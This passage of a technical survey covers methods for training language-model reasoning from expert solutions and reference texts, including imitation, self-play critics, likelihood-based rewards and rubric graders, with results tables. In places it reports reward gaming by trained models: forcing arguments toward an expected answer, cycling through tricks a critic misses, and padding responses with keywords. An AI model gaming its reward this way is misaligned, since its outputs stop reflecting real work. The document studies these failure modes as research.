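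This simple version works for ordinary instruction-tuned models. Reasoning models such as Qwen3, however, tend to mention the solution they were given and check their own work less. For these models, DAIL uses two copies of the model and gives the expert solution to only one. The copy without the solution proposes each token. The token is kept if the copy with the solution gives it at least a set probability. Otherwise, the copy with the solution generates the token instead.

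Rewriting introduces a new fault. A model that knows where the argument must end can force its way there, for instance by ignoring the irrational part of a number because the expected result is an integer. Plain SFT on the rewritten solutions teaches this trick along with the sound steps. DAIL therefore replaces the usual loss with

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(M_\theta \,\|\, M_{\text{full}}\big) - \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(M_\theta \,\|\, M_{\text{results}}\big)\Big].$$

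KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. At each token *t* of the rewritten solution, *M_θ* is the prediction of the model in training, which is given only the problem. *M*_full comes from a frozen copy that is also given the whole expert solution. *M*_results comes from a frozen copy that is given only a list of the solution's intermediate results, and so tends to skip the steps between them. Training moves the model's predictions towards *M*_full and, with a strength γ between 0 and 1, away from *M*_results.

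The first test used 417 problems from past AIME competitions, each of which the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had failed to solve in 32 attempts. DAIL, which uses the written expert solutions, raised pass@k on newer AIME problems and on two harder benchmarks, most clearly when the model had many tries. Direct SFT on the expert solutions and STaR's rationalization, which reveals only the final answer, both made the model worse than it was before training. GRPO also lowered pass@k, apparently because the model overfitted to a few lucky successes.

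Plain imitation did best on the 417 training problems, whose solutions the model had learned, but made the model worse at solving new problems. This was true for both the expert solutions and the rewritten ones.

The second test more directly addresses whether rationales can work without answers. Mendes and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters on 669 olympiad proofs, which have no final answer to check. On benchmarks with checkable answers, the trained models matched the original models with about half as many tokens, and had higher pass@128 at equal length. So gold rationales without final answers can improve a reasoning model, at least under these conditions. But the tests cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens or fewer, while the model that Li and colleagues trained on long solutions averaged almost 16,000 tokens on AIME problems. Some of the gain may therefore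 come from learning to reason more briefly. Using proofs also meant that the study couldn't compare rationales with answer labels on the same problems.

*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* keeps the expert solutions unchanged but requires the model to copy them less closely. It splits each solution into steps. Given the problem and the steps so far, the model reasons in its own words and then writes the next step. The reward, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the text of this step is to the expert's. The private reasoning is not rewarded directly, so the model can use it to work out whatever the expert skipped.

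### What happens when the solutions are damaged?

Experiments with deliberately damaged solutions help show which parts of a solution matter for imitation. Li and colleagues started from the 4,618 correct QwQ solutions, each of which has a long exploratory part, with doubts and changes of approach, followed by a clean step-by-step solution. They damaged the text in various ways and fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on each version. For the wrong-answer version, they used the same number of QwQ attempts with incorrect results. The table gives accuracy in percent, with an average over four mathematics benchmarks.

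| Training text | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model before SFT) | 16.7 | 54.2 |
| Correct solutions | 40.0 | 66.3 |
| Attempts with wrong final answers | 30.0 | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 30.0 | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| All exploratory steps shuffled | 23.3 | 56.1 |
| All exploratory steps deleted | 13.3 | 49.5 |
| All exploratory steps swapped for steps from other solutions | 10.0 | 44.5 |

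(The paper prints 56.7 as the first average, but the four scores behind it average 54.2.)

Training on wrong answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points on average, and most of that came from AIME 2024, where the 10-point difference amounts to three problems. Shuffling the steps lowered accuracy by more than 10 points. The model trained on shuffled steps began over 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider, so it had learned the words that go with checking but not how to check. Removing such words from the training text lowered accuracy by just 3.3 points.

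Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a long solution matters far more than the content of its steps. The model probably knew most of the mathematics already and learned from the examples to explore and check. That would explain why wrong numbers did little harm, up to the point where every digit was random. Errors in human solutions could do more harm, because those solutions contain little exploration and their value lies mostly in their content. An attempt by QwQ that ends in a wrong answer may also be sound for most of its length.

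The version with all exploratory steps deleted is the closest to an ordinary reference solution. It keeps a correct, complete explanation and the right final answer, yet training the model to imitate it lowered the model's score by 4.7 points.

None of these experiments compares training on the same solutions with and without their final answers, which would most directly test what the answer adds. The wrong-answer result and the answer's tiny share of the loss both suggest that the difference would be small under SFT. But even a wrong answer shows the model where to stop and how to present a result, so removing the answer could have a different effect from making it wrong.

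### Learning to pass for the reference

SFT shows the model good text but never contrasts it with the model's own. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, add that contrast without any answer check. In their method, SPIN, the current model writes a response *y′* to each prompt *x* in the dataset, which also holds a reference response *y*. The next model then minimizes

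$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y'\mid x)}\right)\right],\qquad \ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z}).$$

At the start, the new model is identical to the old one, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With λ = 1, making the reference twice as probable and the old response half as probable lowers the loss to 0.22. The new model then writes the responses for the next round. Once its responses have the same distribution as the references, no further change lowers the loss, so the references limit what the model can learn.

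Chen and colleagues applied SPIN to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT on the same dialogues. Over four rounds, the model's average on six general benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, while further passes of SFT added less than one point. The first round alone raised its GSM8K score by more than 10 points. The dialogues were general conversations generated by an OpenAI model, and the researchers did not compare SPIN with rewards for correct answers.

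Cai and colleagues make that comparison with RARO, a method in which one model plays two roles. As the policy, it reasons about a problem and gives an answer. As the critic, it sees this answer next to the reference answer, in either order, and must say which is the reference or declare a tie. The rewards are

$$R_{\text{policy}} = \mathbf{1}(\text{critic picks the policy's answer}) + \tau_{\text{pol}}\,\mathbf{1}(\text{tie}),$$

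$$R_{\text{critic}} = \mathbf{1}(\text{critic picks the reference}) + \tau_{\text{crit}}\,\mathbf{1}(\text{tie}).$$

For DeepMath, a large set of mathematics problems, τ_pol was 0.6 and τ_crit was 0.55. Declaring a tie therefore gives the critic the highest expected reward whenever its confidence is below 55%. GRPO trains the policy and critic together, and the critic also trains on old answers. Without those old answers, the policy cycled through tricks that the critic no longer detected, and the smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%.

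The other test in mathematics was Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an expression equal to 24 from four given numbers. The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5 models of three sizes:

| Training | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 3B | DeepMath, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 44.2 |
| SFT | 40.7 | 35.7 | 39.0 | 42.3 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 41.3 | 49.1 | 57.5 |
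| RLVR | 57.7 | 50.9 | 55.8 | 66.2 |

On DeepMath, RARO achieved 55% to 60% of RLVR's improvement. It needed more training steps than RLVR on Countdown, and each step took 15% to 32% longer.

We can learn little about gold rationales from these figures, however, because Cai and colleagues discarded DeepMath's worked solutions and used only the final answers as references. The SFT models learned to answer without reasoning first, which makes them a weak baseline. When the policy's answer is identical to the reference, the critic can't tell them apart, so a tie works much like marking the answer correct. RARO learned to act as an answer checker from the same labels. Its advantage is clearer in poetry, where no such checker exists. With GPT-5 as the judge, the 7-billion-parameter model's poems beat the human originals 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% after SFT.

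In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) train a critic on full rationales and use its scores as the reward for GRPO. They point out that if all the good examples are expert text and all the bad ones are model text, the critic can succeed by recognising style. To prevent this, they count the model's attempts as good examples if their final answer agrees with the expert's. The bad examples are attempts that disagree and expert solutions into which they inserted errors.

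The method beat SFT on the expert rationales in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, counting the best of three versions of the critic for each combination. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reached 85.8% accuracy when the critic scored only the end of each solution and 38.4% when it scored every token, compared with 70.1% for SFT. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, SFT did better with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, at 47.2% against 43.3%. The method sorts attempts by comparing final answers, so it could not run in this form on a collection of proofs, although Fanconi and colleagues describe it as free of external verifiers.

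## Can the probability of a reference solution serve as a reward?

Answer checks need a result that a program can recognise. SFT accepts any text but gives the model little practice with its own reasoning. Likelihood rewards can use free-form reference text while still training the model on its own reasoning. The model writes a rationale, and the reward depends on how probable the reference text becomes after it. A rationale that solves the problem should make the correct answer easier to predict, so the reward can be computed without a program that compares two answers.

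The model first attempts a problem *x* as usual. The training code keeps the rationale *c* but replaces the model's answer with the reference text *y*, which can be a single number or a long proof. The model then processes the whole sequence once to compute the probability of each reference token given the text before it. This is much faster than generating text. In *NOVER* (2025), one method of this kind, the scoring takes only about 5% of the training time.

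### Probability in place of a check

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, introduce VeriFree, which rewards a rationale with the probability of the whole reference:

$$R_{\text{prob}}(c) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x,c) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,c,y_{<t}).$$

Suppose that only one answer string counts as correct, and that the model assigns it a probability of 0.3 after a given rationale. If the model then samples an answer, a checker gives a reward of 1 in 30% of cases and 0 otherwise, with a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. VeriFree gives the rationale a reward of 0.3 every time, which is the same average without the noise from sampling an answer. The rationales still vary because the model samples them.

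The gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_c[R_{\text{prob}}] = \mathbb{E}_c\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(c\mid x) + \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)\big)\big].$$

The first term in the inner brackets makes good rationales more probable. The second trains the model to write the reference after the rationale, as SFT would. The factor in front weakens both terms when the rationale points to a different answer.

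Zhou and colleagues used VeriFree to train Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with answers of fewer than seven tokens. They also trained the same models with rewards from a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, a model that judges whether two answers agree. On MMLU-Pro, the models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters reached 46.9%, 63.5% and 67.2% accuracy with VeriFree, and 47.0%, 63.0% and 65.9% with the verifier, so the verifier brought no clear benefit.

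Joining the rationale to the reference takes some care, because a tokenizer can group the same characters differently when different text follows, giving the model a sequence it would never have produced. Zhou and colleagues cut the attempt one character before the end of the tag that opens the answer, where no token can span the cut. When they cut after the full tag instead, training became unstable.

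Rewarding the probability of an exact string can also give too little credit to correct answers written in another form. If the reference is 8/5, a rationale that leads the model to write 1.6 may earn little. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent forms of each answer in mathematics, accuracy improved only slightly. The problem may be larger for answers in ordinary language, since *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that probability rewards undervalue correct paraphrases. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) keeps the model's own answer and measures how probable the reference is given that answer, so an answer that agrees with the reference in different words can still score well.

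### Averages and ranks

A long reference is likely to contain at least one token that the model finds improbable, and a single factor of 0.0001 ruins the product. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, use the average token probability instead:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(c) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,c,y_{<t}),$$

where |*y*| is the number of tokens in the reference. Their example has three tokens with probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. If the first probability rises to 0.05, the product grows fivefold, from 0.0063 to 0.0315, while the average only moves from 0.54 to 0.55. They also subtract the score that the reference gets without a rationale, so that easily guessed answers earn little, and they drop problems on which all attempts score nearly the same.

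RLPR trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 77,000 questions from outside mathematics and averaged 53.6% over seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for a rule-based answer check, 52.0% for a model trained with a learned verifier and 49.4% for VeriFree. Replacing the average of the token probabilities with their product lowered accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of problems that require known theorems, from 55.4% to 33.5%. VeriFree's limit of six tokens per answer avoids the worst of this problem but excludes much of the data.

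One measure of a reward's quality is how often it scores a correct attempt higher than a wrong one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Yu, Ji and colleagues had people mark attempts at 50 general questions. The rule-based check ranked the attempts correctly 61% of the time, the learned verifier 69%, and RLPR's reward about 90%. On mathematics, the rule-based check scored 95%, which leaves little room for improvement. Adding RLPR's reward to the rule-based check when training on mathematical data raised the score on one benchmark by 4.0 points and lowered it on another by 1.0.

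Long rationales may weaken these rewards. In *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration*, Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the probability of the reference often settles into a narrow range as the rationale grows, so good and bad attempts receive almost the same reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which magnifies the small differences that remain. This finding is compatible with Yu, Ji and colleagues' report that their reward hardly correlates with length, since rewards can bunch together without rising or falling on average. A method that corrects for the bunching beat the best earlier method by up to 4.0% on six of seven benchmarks.

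*NOVER* bases the reward only on how the attempts rank. It ranks them by the perplexity of the reference (the exponential of its negative average log-probability per token), adjusted for the length of the rationale. For questions with objective answers, only the best attempt in a group earns the reward, while open-ended tasks give partial rewards by rank. Across seven tasks, from general questions to stories and translation, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 averaged 47.3% with NOVER and 38.9% after SFT on the same data. For the general questions, the researchers had removed references that were only a number, a word or a sentence. Rewarding likelihood can therefore work better than imitation on some longer texts, although none of these tasks consisted of mathematical proofs.

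### The logarithm and the Jensen bound

SFT maximizes the log-probability of the reference. For a model that reasons first, the matching quantity is log π(*y*|*x*), where π(*y*|*x*) averages the probability of the reference over every rationale the model might write. Nobody can list all those rationales, and a few samples don't give an unbiased estimate of the gradient. Tang and colleagues therefore maximize a lower bound:

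$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \log\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)\big] = L(\theta).$$

The inequality is Jensen's. The logarithm curves downwards, so the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. If the reference has probability 0.9 under one rationale and 0.1 under another, and the two rationales are equally likely, the left side is log 0.5 = −0.69 and the right side is (−0.11 − 2.30)/2 = −1.20. The two sides are equal only if every rationale gives the reference the same probability.

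To find the gradient of the bound, write the expectation as a sum and apply the product rule:

$$\nabla L = \sum_c \nabla\pi_\theta(c\mid x)\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c) + \sum_c \pi_\theta(c\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c).$$

Since ∇π equals π∇log π, this becomes

$$\nabla L = \mathbb{E}_c\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(c\mid x) + \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)\big].$$

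The first term is reinforcement learning on the rationale, with the log-probability of the reference as the reward. In practice, training subtracts from each attempt's reward the average reward of the other attempts at the same problem. The second term is SFT on the reference, except that the model's own rationale comes before it. Without a rationale, only the SFT term remains.

Zhou and colleagues object to the second term because it gets full weight after every rationale. In their example, the rationale concludes that 7 apples are left, but the correct answer is 6. The term still trains the model to write 6 after this rationale, which teaches it that the answer needn't follow from the reasoning. VeriFree would give this case little weight, because 6 is improbable after such a rationale.

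Tang and colleagues' experiments partly support the objection. On MATH, they got the best results with a weight between 0 and 0.01 on the second term, but on proofs they needed a weight of about 1. Their explanation is that a rationale for a short-answer problem already contains the solution, while a rationale for a proof tends to be an outline, and the model still has to learn to write the proof.

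They also tighten the bound by averaging the probabilities of *G* rationales before taking the logarithm. This is the group reward of their method, JEPO (Jensen's evidence lower bound policy optimization):

$$R_{\text{group}} = \log\Big(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c_i)\Big).$$

As *G* grows, the expected group reward approaches log π(*y*|*x*). Each rationale's advantage is the group reward minus the same quantity computed without that rationale.

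Suppose a short answer has probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.0001 under four rationales for the same problem. The table shows the GRPO advantages for the first two rewards and JEPO's advantages before rescaling.

| Probability of the answer | Its logarithm | Advantage, probability reward | Advantage, log-probability reward | Advantage, JEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | +1.70 | +1.09 | +1.42 |
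| 0.1 | −2.30 | −0.26 | +0.59 | −0.11 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −0.70 | −0.13 | −0.27 |
| 0.0001 | −9.21 | −0.75 | −1.56 | −0.29 |

The probability reward encourages the best rationale and treats the last two almost alike, although one makes the answer a hundred times more probable than the other. The log-probability reward is most sensitive to differences between low probabilities. It discourages the worst rationale most strongly and encourages the second-best, which the probability reward discourages. JEPO also takes a logarithm, but its advantages resemble those of the probability reward because only the best rationale contributes much to the group's average.

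### Why long references need a logarithm

For short answers, either scale can work. Now take a proof of 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.11 nats per token (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm). The typical token then has a probability of about 0.33, which is quite high, but the whole proof has a log-probability of 200 × −1.11 = −222 and a probability of

$$e^{-222} \approx 4\times 10^{-97}.$$

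A better rationale might raise each token's log-probability by 0.01 nats. The solution's log-probability would then rise from −222 to −220, a difference that training can use. Its probability would become about seven times larger, but 3 × 10⁻⁹⁶ is still practically zero. Dividing by the group's standard deviation could in principle magnify the difference, but a standard 32-bit number can't hold a positive value below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer would store both rewards as zero. VeriFree's second term would also vanish, because it has the same probability as a factor. RLPR's reward, the average token probability, would stay near a third or above, so it also remains usable.

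### What happens with short answers?

The methods above come from separate papers with different models and data. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compare them under common conditions. They trained two instruction-tuned models of 3 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, on four datasets:

- MATH, with about 7,000 training problems and short answers
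- DeepScaleR, with about 39,000 mathematics problems and short answers
- NuminaProof, with about 50,000 proofs from the NuminaMath collection
- Alpaca, with about 50,000 general instructions and mostly long responses

The two baselines were reinforcement learning with a binary check that required an exact match with the reference answer, and SFT on the reference without any rationale. For MATH and DeepScaleR, the researchers discarded the worked solutions and used only the final answers as references. These two tests therefore show whether likelihood can replace the checking program, but not whether a worked solution can replace the label.

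The table gives accuracy in percent for groups of 32 attempts. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token instead of sampling.

| Model and data | Decoding | Binary check | Probability | Average probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | Greedy | 42.7 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 43.3 |
| Llama, MATH | Sampled | 41.4 | 41.4 | 38.4 | 34.7 |
| Qwen, MATH | Greedy | 55.9 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 56.8 |
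| Qwen, MATH | Sampled | 55.4 | 53.3 | 47.3 | 44.2 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | Greedy | 28.6 | 31.8 | 30.8 | 32.4 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | Sampled | 28.5 | 28.5 | 21.7 | 18.0 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | Greedy | 38.3 | 38.7 | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | Sampled | 38.6 | 36.8 | 28.8 | 25.8 |

With greedy decoding, the likelihood rewards match the binary check or beat it, mostly by small margins, and each result averages only two runs. With groups of four attempts, the log-probability reward fell below the binary check in three of the four cases, so it is safer to call the two kinds of reward about equal than to call the likelihood rewards better. SFT reached only 14.4% with Llama on MATH, but that model had to give the answer immediately.

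Models trained with the log-probability reward lose up to 14 points of accuracy when their answers are sampled instead of decoded greedily. An example shows why. Suppose that after a rationale, answer A is correct 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time. The expected log-probability is highest when the model gives A and B these same probabilities. Greedy decoding then chooses A and is right 70% of the time, but sampling is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. The expected probability reward is highest when the model always answers A, so sampling and greedy decoding are both right 70% of the time.

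Because its predictions are more spread out, the model trained with log-probability is less often confidently wrong. For Qwen on MATH, the reference answers had a perplexity of 1.55 after training with log-probability, 1.99 after SFT and 8.25 after training with the binary check. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suspect that sampling also explains why log-probability looked weaker than the binary check in Tang and colleagues' work, which evaluated only sampled answers.

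Likelihood should help more when a checker often fails on answers that are still fairly short. Tang and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on problems from NuminaMath, including many with answers that their checker can't handle. They graded the results with the checker and, where it found no match, with a majority vote of five verdicts from a language model. On the problems the checker couldn't handle, JEPO improved faster than the binary reward and ended slightly higher. A combined method, which used JEPO only when every attempt at a problem failed the check, kept this advantage and learned about as fast as the binary reward when graded by the checker alone. SFT on NuminaMath's worked solutions helped too, but less than any of the reinforcement learning runs.

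### Credit for individual steps

Like an answer check, a likelihood reward gives every token in a rationale the same advantage. Several methods from 2026 use the reference solution to assign credit at a finer level.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures the average log-probability of the correct answer after each step. A step earns credit only if it raises this value above its earlier maximum. If the values after four steps are −3, −2, −2.5 and −1, the third step earns nothing and the fourth earns credit for passing −2. The method uses these scores to apply length penalties to the less useful steps, and it still needs an outcome reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes P2S, a method in which the model generates candidate rationales while seeing the answer. P2S then selects the rationale that makes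 the reference most probable and uses it to guide the steps.

Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, start with a log-probability reward and adjust the advantage token by token. For each token *c_t* of the rationale, they compute

$$s_t = \log\pi_\theta(c_t\mid x,y,c_{<t}) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(c_t\mid x,c_{<t}).$$

The first probability comes from the current model with the answer in its prompt, and the second from the frozen starting model without it. A high score means that the token fits the answer well. Piao and Park standardize the scores within each rationale, limit extreme values and scale the results to weights *w_t* between −1 and 1. If *A* is the advantage of the whole attempt, each token receives

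$$A_t = A + 0.1\,|A|\,w_t.$$

An advantage of 1.0 thus becomes a value between 0.9 and 1.1, and the adjustment can never change its sign.

They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on about 21,000 questions, again with short reference answers. With a binary reward, the model averaged 31.5% on seven mathematics and science benchmarks and 34.6% on four general ones. The log-probability reward alone gave averages of 31.5% and 36.4%, and adding the token adjustment raised them to 34.0% and 37.0%. Without the two limits on the adjustment, the general average fell to 34.3% and training fluctuated sharply.

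The gains from the token adjustment look fragile. More than half of the 2.5-point gain in mathematics and science comes from one benchmark, AMC 2023, which has 40 problems, so a 10-point rise means four more correct answers. The gains also depend heavily on setting the adjustment's strength to 0.1. When Piao and Park tried 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4, the general average was each time at least 1.4 points below that of the log-probability reward alone. The evidence here is stronger for using log-probability as a reward than for dividing it among tokens.

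### Why the rationale disappears on proofs

Each reference in NuminaProof is a full proof with no final answer, so the proof is the only supervision. The model first writes its own reasoning, and the reward is the likelihood it then assigns to the human proof. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used groups of four attempts and measured the log-probability of proofs the models had not trained on. A reasoning length of five tokens means the model wrote no reasoning, because the count includes formatting.

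| Training | Llama, nats per token | Llama, rationale length | Qwen, nats per token | Qwen, rationale length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.287 | 474 | −1.184 | 226 |
| Probability | −1.286 | 470 | −1.186 | 225 |
| Average probability | −1.116 | 9 | −1.022 | 10 |
| Log-probability | −1.112 | 9 | −1.017 | 5 |
| JEPO | −1.110 | 34 | −1.022 | 14 |
| SFT without a rationale | −1.113 | 5 | −1.017 | 5 |

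The models learned nothing from the probability reward, as expected from the 200-token calculation. The log-probability reward raised the likelihood of the proofs, but only to the level that SFT reaches, and the models stopped reasoning. When the rationale is almost empty, only the SFT-like term has much effect, so the method becomes SFT with extra computation. On Alpaca, too, rationales shrank to fewer than 20 tokens and the results matched SFT.

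Kwiatkowski and colleagues can explain how the shrinking starts. They sampled 1,000 rationales for each of 100 problems from the untrained Llama model. Among rationales for the same problem, longer ones tended to give the reference a lower log-probability, both on proofs and on MATH. Rewarding log-probability therefore favours short rationales at first. On MATH, the rationales shortened early in training and then grew back, presumably because the model needs to work out the answer. When the reward was the probability instead, length on MATH had a slightly positive correlation with the reward, and the rationales didn't shrink.

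It is harder to explain why the length never recovers on proofs. One hypothesis is that training takes longer to identify what helps in a long rationale, so the model shifts to short ones before long ones have had time to improve. But this doesn't explain why the early dip on MATH occurs only with log-probability, and it suggests that forcing rationales to stay long should eventually help. Another hypothesis is that a long reference gives the model enough tokens to do the reasoning internally as it predicts the proof. The scoring may add to this effect. When the model predicts the tenth line of a proof, it can see the first nine lines of the human version, so its own rationale may have little left to contribute.

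The researchers tried three remedies:

- A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model kept the rationales longer, but the proofs became less probable.
- A penalty for each token below a minimum length, with minimums from 100 to 500, had the same result.
- For a "warm start", they first trained the model to predict proofs after its own rationales, without training the rationales themselves. Later reinforcement learning then kept 100 to 200 tokens of reasoning but still only matched SFT.

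The warm start is the most informative of the three. The untrained model predicted a proof better directly after the problem than after a rationale, perhaps because the extra text in between was unlike its training data. The warm start removed this handicap and preserved part of the rationale, but the remaining reasoning didn't make the proof any easier to predict.

### Does longer training change the result?

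Tang and colleagues report a better outcome for JEPO. They trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on proofs from the same collection, which held about 58,000 before they set some aside for testing. JEPO gave the test proofs a higher likelihood than SFT did after the same number of passes through the data, and its likelihood also levelled off higher. When they removed the SFT-like term from JEPO, the 70-billion-parameter model levelled off at a lower likelihood.

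The two studies differ in several ways. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, Tang and colleagues trained about ten times longer. They also used 64 or 128 problems per update instead of 8, a learning rate 25 times lower, and larger models. Any of these differences could let useful rationales develop before the preference for short ones removes them. JEPO also outperformed SFT in one of the 3-billion-parameter runs, with Llama, but only by 0.002 nats per token.

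However, JEPO uses more computation than SFT in each pass through the data, because it generates four rationales per proof and trains on the proof after each one. The varied text before the proof might itself reduce overfitting, even if the model gets no useful ideas from it. So a better likelihood than SFT's doesn't by itself show that the reasoning helps.

A decisive experiment would train the same model with JEPO and with SFT, using equal computation and training for as long as Tang and colleagues did, and track the length of the rationales. A further SFT run would put fixed rationales in front of the proofs, to separate the benefit of varied text from that of learned reasoning. After training, the researchers could replace each rationale with an empty one or one from a different problem. If the proofs remained just as probable, the rationales would not be helping the model predict them.

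Even a clear win on that test would show only that a model predicts human proofs better. A valid proof can be very improbable given the model's rationale if it takes a different route, and a model can predict the standard phrases of a proof without being able to construct one. Both studies judge their results on proofs by likelihood alone. People, or graders that read the proofs, would need to assess the models' own proofs to determine whether the models prove more theorems.

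## Can a grader score reasoning by comparing it with a reference solution?

A grader scores a solution the model writes itself, unlike a likelihood reward. It compares this solution with the reference solution and returns a score, which GRPO can use in place of an answer check. Some methods use a program to look for pieces of the reference, while others use a language model to judge the argument.

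### Testing for pieces of the reference

The cheapest comparison needs no language model during training. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, developed it for open-ended text, such as advice and explanations. Before training, GPT-4o-mini reads each prompt and its reference response, lists the key points that a response should cover, and extracts a few short keywords for each point. During training, a program finds these keywords in the model's response and records them in order, including repeats. If K_z^m and K_y^m are the keyword sequences for point *m* in the reference and the response, the reward over *M* points is

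$$r_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\text{len}\big(\text{LCS}(K_z^m, K_y^m)\big)}{\max\big(\text{len}(K_z^m),\,\text{len}(K_y^m)\big)}.$$

LCS is the longest common subsequence, the longest series of keywords that occurs in both texts in the same order. Suppose the reference has "risk", "refusal", "rule" and "alternative" for one point, and the response has "refusal", "risk" and "alternative". The LCS has two keywords, so the score is 2/4. A response that goes through all four keywords twice scores 4/8, although it would get full marks under a simple count of the keywords present. When the researchers used such a count, the model padded its responses to fit in more keywords, and its average on five benchmarks was 17.8 instead of 31.1.

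A second reward covers style. GPT-4o-mini writes small programs that check properties such as length and formatting. The total reward is the average of the two.

The figure of 31.1 is for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on 10,000 prompts. SFT on the same prompts reached 26.7, and SFT on ten times as many reached 30.5. GRPO reached 28.8 with a learned reward model and 28.3 when GPT-4o-mini applied a checklist.

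Jiang and colleagues also tried the method on 10,000 problems from MATH. Training with an answer check raised the average on six mathematics benchmarks from 46.1 to 51.9, and the keyword method raised it to 51.1. This is weaker evidence than it seems that references can replace answer labels. Training on the open-ended prompts alone gave 49.8, so most of the gain didn't require mathematical references. A keyword from a worked solution can also be the final answer, in which case the program is still checking the answer.

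*The Imitation Game* (2026) compares intermediate results instead of keywords. Its problems come from programming contest solutions, which have well-defined intermediate outputs. A small judge model compares an attempt with these outputs and counts how many of the reference's steps the attempt completed, so an attempt with a wrong final answer can still earn partial credit.

### Turning the reference into a rubric

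An invalid proof can mention all the right theorems in the right order, so resembling a reference solution doesn't make a proof valid. A grader can instead use a rubric that describes what a proof has to establish, with a language model checking whether the attempt establishes it.

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a seven-point marking scheme for each of 145 competition problems, using the problem and its reference solutions. One problem asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. Its scheme gives one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and two for showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position. It gives two more for deducing that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row, and two for proving that such a polynomial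 can't have only distinct real roots. A proof that stops after the second step gets at most three points. Experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable.

The researchers then had language models grade 435 model-written proofs that experts had also graded. The table shows the average distance from the expert's score, in points out of seven:

| Grader | Problem and proof only | With reference solution | With marking scheme | With both |
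|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |

The reference solution helped every grader, but it helped much more after Gemini had turned it into a marking scheme. Without either, o3 gave weak proofs 1.7 points too many on average. Ma and colleagues suggest that o3 couldn't assess how much progress an incomplete proof represented. The table probably overstates the schemes' benefit somewhat, because the experts used the same ones. When the researchers gave o3 newly generated schemes, its scores differed more from the experts'.

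Rubrics also seem to work better as a training signal when they are based on reference answers. *Checking the Checkers* cites a comparison on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, in which a model trained with such rubrics scored 35.9 and one trained with rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0.

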